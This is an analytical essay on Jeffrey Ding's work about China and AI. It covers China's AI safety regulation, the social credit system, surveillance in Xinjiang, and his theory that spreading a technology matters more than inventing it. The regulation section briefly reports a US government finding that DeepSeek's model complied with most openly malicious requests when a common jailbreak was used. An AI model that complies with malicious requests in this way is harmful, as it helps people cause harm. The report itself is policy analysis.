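In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for better measures "to guard against loss of control" as AI advances. Webster cautions that "control" here means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue, and that Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security. Even so, the speech would have surprised a reader of Ding's report less than someone who believed the myth.

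### Rules and practice

In its plan, the State Council promised initial AI laws, ethical norms and the ability to assess AI safety by 2025. China largely kept to that schedule, though through separate rules rather than one general AI law. By September 2025 it had rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks.

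Much of this regulation is about information. Official guidance from 2024 tells companies to test a chatbot with at least 2,000 questions, and its list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". A company can pass such a test without finding out whether its model would help someone make a weapon. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, does cover loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

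In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed commitments to test their models for dangers and to be more open about safety. Some testing followed. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for severe risks in July 2025, together with tests of Chinese and American models, and DeepSeek included a safety evaluation with its September 2025 paper in *Nature*.

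Outside assessors have rated Chinese AI companies poorly on safety. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Z.ai an F in its safety index of July 2025. In December it raised both to a D and gave Alibaba a D-minus, while the highest-rated American companies received a C-plus. Meta and xAI also received a D, so weak safety practice is not unique to China. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of a government that treats China as a rival, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

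In September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Ding had told Wiblin in 2019 that some cooperation was already happening, mainly through technical standards. His claim that China had a safety debate was correct in 2018 and is more obviously correct now, but the debate is little evidence of how carefully Chinese companies test the models they release.

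### Social credit

Ding repeated a common misreading of the social credit system in his 2018 report. He wrote that the planned system would "constantly monitor and evaluate the activities of each Chinese citizen" and rank each person's trustworthiness, and that the ranking would affect people's mortgages, jobs and children's schools. He did add that the national system was at an early stage and that new privacy rules might hold parts of it back.

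By October 2019 he had changed his mind. He told Wiblin that the high-tech, AI-run system was a misperception, and described what existed as "very low tech" blacklists and credit scoring that did not use machine learning. He credited researchers such as Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who thought Western observers were projecting their worst fears onto China. Ding did not mention that his own report had described much the same high-tech system.

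His later view has held up. China has no national score for individuals. Its best-known blacklist names people who have not obeyed court judgments, usually orders to pay a debt, and bars them from flights and high-speed trains. Some cities tried giving residents points, most famously Rongcheng in Shandong province, where everyone began with 1,000. Much of the social credit system tracks whether companies pay taxes and follow regulations. In December 2020 the State Council told officials to stop creating blacklists and penalties without a legal basis, and the government has since published national lists of the records and penalties it allows. Guidelines issued in March 2025 continued this effort to standardise the system.

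The blacklists can still do serious harm, and Ding agreed that people should worry about what the system might become. But the 2018 description was wrong about what China was building and a poor predictor of what followed.

### Surveillance in Xinjiang

Ding corrected the myth without playing down Chinese surveillance. In the same interview he cited reporting by Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* on facial-recognition systems that counted the faces they identified as those of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region. The systems set off an alarm if the count passed a certain number within a set time. Neighbourhoods outside Xinjiang used them too. Ding said governments were probably right to speak out about Xinjiang's internment camps, since he thought Beijing had acknowledged them only under outside pressure.

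Ding's 2018 report gave police surveillance in Xinjiang half a sentence, saying that the police were experimenting with it in "a particularly volatile region". That was too mild even then, because the police there were already using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathered data on residents and picked out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's app in 2019 and found that the system flagged behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbours. Constant monitoring and evaluation of citizens did exist in China, but the police ran it and aimed it mainly at Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

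In October 2019, the month of Ding's interview, the US government restricted exports to several Chinese AI companies over their involvement in abuses in Xinjiang. They included iFlytek, a member of China's national AI team.

Elsewhere in China people have had a little more room to object. Ding told *Asterisk* about Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who criticised plans for facial recognition in the Beijing metro, and about public resistance to keeping the health codes that had tracked people during the pandemic. Rules in force since June 2025 bar businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. They still allow facial recognition cameras in public places where public security requires them, so the police can continue the surveillance that Ding described.

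## Does spreading AI matter more than inventing it, and is China weak at it?

Ding's 2018 corrections were about what China was doing with AI. By the 2019 interview, he was also asking how a new technology changes the balance of power between countries, and he had begun to think that most people focused too much on who invented it. He later developed this idea into a general theory and concluded from it that China was weaker in AI than its research record suggested.

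### From missiles to machine tools

When Wiblin asked whether the United States and China would have an AI arms race, Ding said he expected competition over particular military uses but thought the Cold War was a poor guide. Americans could worry about a "missile gap" because missiles can be counted, but AI would change an army's logistics, communications and intelligence all at once, so nobody can count how much of it an army has. He also told Wiblin and Harris that the two countries would compete over "who will be able to adopt AI across different manufacturing systems".

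Countries can race without a clear measure of who is ahead, so his point about counting shows only that an AI race would lack one. Even the missile gap was a miscount, because the United States was ahead at the time. And since 2022 Washington has had something in AI it can count, advanced chips. His point about manufacturing doesn't depend on counting, and it became the basis of his later work.

Ding preferred to compare AI with electricity. A generator was of little use until engineers had built power stations, transmission lines and transformers, and factory owners had replaced the central steam engine with motors that let workers run each machine at its own speed. He took this approach from *Networks of Power*, Thomas Hughes's history of electrification, and wanted people to describe AI in the same detail.

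In his London talk, Ding suggested the "industrial internet" as one candidate for such a system in China. It connects factory machines so that managers can predict when one will need maintenance. CASIC, a Chinese state-owned aerospace company, was building a platform for it in competition with Germany's Siemens and America's General Electric. When CASIC and Siemens agreed to work together, Xi Jinping and Angela Merkel attended the signing.

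### The theory

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, first released in 2023, Ding (2024) distinguished a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce things that are new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. Most comparisons of countries treat the two as one ability. A country whose innovation capacity is much greater than its diffusion capacity has a "diffusion deficit", and Ding argued that analysts who look only at its inventions will overestimate its prospects.

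His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) uses the same idea to explain why some countries overtake others. It concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses in most industries, and need further inventions in those industries before they raise productivity. Those gains may take decades, partly because factories have to change their layout and firms have to retrain people. In that time, other countries can learn the technology, and the inventor's head start can disappear. Ding argues that success then depends most on how many ordinary engineers can adapt the technology to the needs of, say, a textile mill or a warehouse. He calls the schools, training schemes and technical associations that produce such engineers "skill infrastructure".

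The older view among scholars of great powers is that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits while rivals are shut out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who described this as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that holds this view will fund elite laboratories and try to stop secrets from leaking, while one that believes in diffusion will spend more on community colleges and on helping small firms adopt existing technology.

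Some economic research supports Ding's emphasis. In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee (*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*), Ding (2023) cited an estimate that 93% of the growth in rich countries' total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) came from knowledge that originated abroad. Another study he cited found that later productivity was more closely related to how widely information about new products and processes spread than to research spending or patents. But he acknowledged that countries that are good at inventing technology are usually also good at spreading it, since the country that invents a method has a head start in using it.

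### Why America overtook Britain

America's rise illustrates the argument. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States and Germany caught up with Britain, and many historians credit new industries such as electricity, chemicals and steel. Ding objected that electricity and chemicals spread so slowly that they probably did little for productivity before 1914. He also argued that if chemicals had been decisive, Germany should have become the productivity leader rather than the United States, because German chemists and chemical companies were the best in the world.

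Ding credited machine tools. Turret lathes and milling machines could cut metal so precisely that any copy of a part would fit any copy of the product, and workers no longer had to file each piece to fit by hand. American gunmakers used the method early, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars took it up, so improvements in one trade could help the others. The United States also had ways of spreading the skills. An 1862 law gave the states federal land to fund colleges that taught "agriculture and the mechanic arts", and engineers agreed on standard screw threads so that parts from different workshops would fit together.

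The timing is Ding's best evidence, since electricity could not have raised productivity in factories that did not yet use it. It is harder to show that machine tools spread because of American training. The United States also had cheap natural resources and a very large market for identical goods, which made expensive machinery worth buying. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was asking how technology produced a country's economic leadership, if it did, rather than offering a complete explanation of why countries become great powers.

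### The other cases and the test

Ding's account of Britain in the first industrial revolution is similar. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machinery spread through many industries. In the article, he uses the Soviet Union as his example of a diffusion deficit. After the Second World War, Western analysts were impressed by Soviet science and overestimated the Soviet economy.

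Japan is the most useful case for telling the theories apart. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy. It should have, according to the leading-sector theory. Ding argues that Japan fell short because computers spread more widely in American businesses, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

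In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang suggests a simpler explanation for why Japan didn't catch up with America. Japan had far fewer people, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the American economy, whereas China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's income per person. Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size. At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan reached about 85% of American income per person and 71% of America's total output, while China's total output is now around 65% of America's. His reply shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but not that slow computerisation stopped it. Japan also suffered a financial crash and an ageing population.

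In the book's statistical chapter, Ding looks beyond the great powers and finds that countries with better training in software engineering adopted computers more widely. This supports the link between skills and diffusion, but the claim that diffusion then decides which country leads still rests on a few historical cases.

Two criticisms in the roundtable concern whether anyone can use the theory to make predictions. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to say in advance which institutions are good at spreading a technology, since otherwise anyone can call a country's institutions effective after it has succeeded. Ding conceded that he had not specified this. Drezner objects that nobody knows a technology is general-purpose until it has spread. Ding answered that researchers can get early signs from patents by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner's objection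 matters much less for AI now that people in so many occupations use it. Wei and Solingen's criticism still applies to China, where it is unclear whether a state-led campaign should count as a strength or a weakness.

### How Ding measured China

In his Senate testimony, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted some of those indicators into two groups. Innovation capacity included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. Diffusion capacity included how closely its businesses and universities work together. He then averaged each country's world rankings on these indicators and added other evidence.

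| Measure | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank for innovation capacity, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank for diffusion capacity, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology, from a 2017 report | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

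China ranked almost level with America in innovation but about 20 places behind it in diffusion. America also ranked lower in diffusion than in innovation, so Ding's case depends on the gap between the two rankings being about twice as large for China. As with his AI Potential Index, the result depends on which indicators he chose and on weighting them equally. An average of rankings also doesn't show how much further a technology has spread in one country than in another.

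The cloud figures are better evidence, because companies usually reach AI models through the cloud. *China's AI Implementation Gap*, a later essay by Ding, explains why Chinese firms were slow to adopt cloud services. Internet censorship and rules on keeping data inside the country cut small businesses off from foreign services, and large state-owned companies worried about handing their data to an outside provider. A 2020 report found that less than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. Ding also cites slow adoption of key industrial software.

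His evidence on skills is mixed. He uses the count of universities publishing at a leading conference to show where students can get a decent AI education, but publishing there is a sign of good research, which is closer to innovation capacity. It is weak evidence of whether a college can train the technicians a furniture factory needs. A Chinese labour ministry estimate that the country was short of 5 million AI workers is more relevant, as is a white paper, co-written by Baidu, which said many universities lacked the computing power and data for practical training.

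Ding was wrong when he told the Senate that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt robots. Figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, show that by 2021 China already had more industrial robots per factory worker than the United States. Much of his other evidence was old by the time he used it. The data on cloud computing and information technology came from 2017 and 2018, before the pandemic moved a great deal of business online, so they describe China in those years better than in 2023.

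Ding also looked at language models. A Chinese technology outlet he had translated described an "impassable chasm" between the models and their use in industry. It said that models did badly at specialised tasks and cost too much to adapt, and that companies could not easily tell which was best. Ding noted that the problem was not limited to China, since only 7% of Americans in a 2024 survey said they used ChatGPT every day.

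### China adopts a diffusion policy

Ding described the State Council's 2017 plan as centred on innovation, since its main goal was to lead the world in it. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" programme that aims instead to spread the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Under the guidelines, smart devices and AI agents should reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In January 2026 eight government bodies added a plan for manufacturing, with goals for 2027 that include 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 model applications.

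A state that can order its own hospitals, banks and power companies to adopt a technology may spread it faster than Ding allowed. In early 2025, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, Chinese city governments and hospitals announced that they had installed it. But an installed model may do little useful work, and an official with a 70% target has a reason to count generously. In the roundtable, the historian Victor Seow asks what counts as successful uptake, "and according to whose metrics?" Under AI Plus, a phone with an unused assistant could help meet the target while adding nothing to productivity.

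### What the adoption figures count

Estimates of how many people in China use AI conflict. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft estimated that only about 16% of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 28% in the United States. Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for differences between countries, so it may miss many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. The Chinese survey counts anyone who uses generative AI, however little, and neither figure measures productivity.

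Business use of AI matters more to Ding's theory, but the evidence on it is thinner. The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. In mid-2025, about 9% said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The figure rose to around 17% after the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, which shows how much the wording affects the measured adoption rate. The Chinese government publishes no equivalent survey, so nobody can say with confidence which country's firms use AI more. Ding's cloud figures showed a large American lead in 2018, but no comparison of similar quality shows whether China has since caught up.

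Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the IFR. These figures only count installations, and most industrial robots repeat fixed movements without any advanced AI. Still, they are evidence that Chinese manufacturers can adopt an expensive technology at scale, including one that other countries pioneered. A country with a severe diffusion deficit should find that difficult.

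Chinese models have also spread abroad. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads measure access rather than use, but OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, reported that Chinese open-weight models handled an average of about 13% of its weekly traffic over roughly the same period, and nearly 30% in some weeks. On Ding's theory, the gains from a technology go to whoever puts it to work, so foreign use of Chinese models is not the Chinese victory in diffusion that commentators often take it to be. For example, when the American company Airbnb runs its customer service partly on Alibaba's Qwen model, most of the productivity gain is American.

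### Will the gains take decades?

The historical cases involve long delays, but AI may spread faster than electricity did because firms can get it over the internet without rebuilding anything. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers and the internet took longer to reach that share. The economists also estimated that generative AI was helping with at most 3.5% of working hours, so its use for work had spread much more slowly than the number of people trying it.

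Wei and Solingen suggest that AI could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. If AI agents can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, a shortage of engineers matters less. Ding would then be wrong about what limits diffusion, even if he were right that diffusion decides which country gains most. China would benefit, since a shortage of skilled people is central to his argument that it is weak at diffusion. But agents can't remove every obstacle he identified, since a state company that won't send its data to the cloud may not trust an agent with it either.

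Weak demand could also hold China back. Chinese factory prices fell from late 2022 through 2025, and companies in price wars have little to spend on reorganising their work. They may buy a robot that cuts costs at once and put off software whose benefits are uncertain. Ding argued that China needed AI because its productivity growth had slowed. He cited estimates that total factor productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after. The slowdown gives the government a strong motive to promote AI, but a firm will buy it only if it expects to profit.

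Ding's view had changed little by October 2025. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, he wrote that the United States was "well positioned to win" the race to spread AI, and complained that its policymakers were fixated on stopping inventions from leaking to China. He warned them against turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers. He also suggested that decentralised systems might be better at training people for a new general-purpose technology, because they can respond faster when the demand for skills changes. He called this a question for further research. AI Plus will test it, but the results that matter are productivity figures for the industries that adopt AI, and those will take years to collect.

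### The limits of the theory

Ding told the Senate that his argument was mainly about long-run economic growth. He accepted that putting innovation first may be right for military power, prestige and control over supply chains. He and Allan Dafoe have argued that general-purpose technologies also change armed forces broadly and after a delay, and that the advantage goes to militaries backed by strong industries. This would fit AI in logistics or maintenance better than an AI hacking tool, because an intelligence agency that gets such a tool a few months before its rivals can use it at once, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.
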